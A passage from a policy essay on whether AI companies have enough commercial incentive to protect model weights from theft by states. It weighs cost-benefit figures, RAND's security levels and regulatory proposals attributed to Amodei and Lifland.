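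Amodei (2026) likewise warned in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He heads a company in that race, which gives him an interest in rules that bind his competitors too, but also makes him well placed to observe the pressure.

The opposing argument is that companies already have strong reasons to protect their weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. No company wants to spend that much on a product and see someone else sell it. A publicized theft would also embarrass a company that sells to banks and governments. Anthropic can afford to protect its weights, since its stock market debut in November raised $81 billion, while RAND expects a state to spend at most $1 billion on a single attack.

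These incentives are real, but they are strongest against rivals and criminals. An intelligence agency that quietly uses a stolen model takes no customers from its maker, though it could do great harm to other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and that a $50 million measure would make the theft two percentage points less likely:

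- Benefit to the company: 2% of $1 billion = $20 million
- Benefit to everyone, including the company: 2% of $10 billion = $200 million

For society, the measure is well worth its cost, but a company that considers only its own losses would reject it. A laboratory acting on commercial motives alone may therefore stop at about SL3, roughly the level at which Thiergart placed most laboratories.

Amodei believes competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over, and he says other companies then become more interested in those practices. This may work for policies that applicants can read about, but it works less well for security, because much of it is secret and a good system produces no visible result. The rise in Anthropic's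 share price suggests that investors do not always punish caution, though one morning's trading after a record stock market debut is weak evidence.

Rules that applied to every company would remove much of the competitive penalty. Amodei proposes that the government could block a company from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless its safety and security had improved to match. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, but would rather slow progress by capping the computing power used for AI research. He also warns that officials would have to make contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. RAND's scale would give officials concrete measures to check for, but the experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop theft by states.
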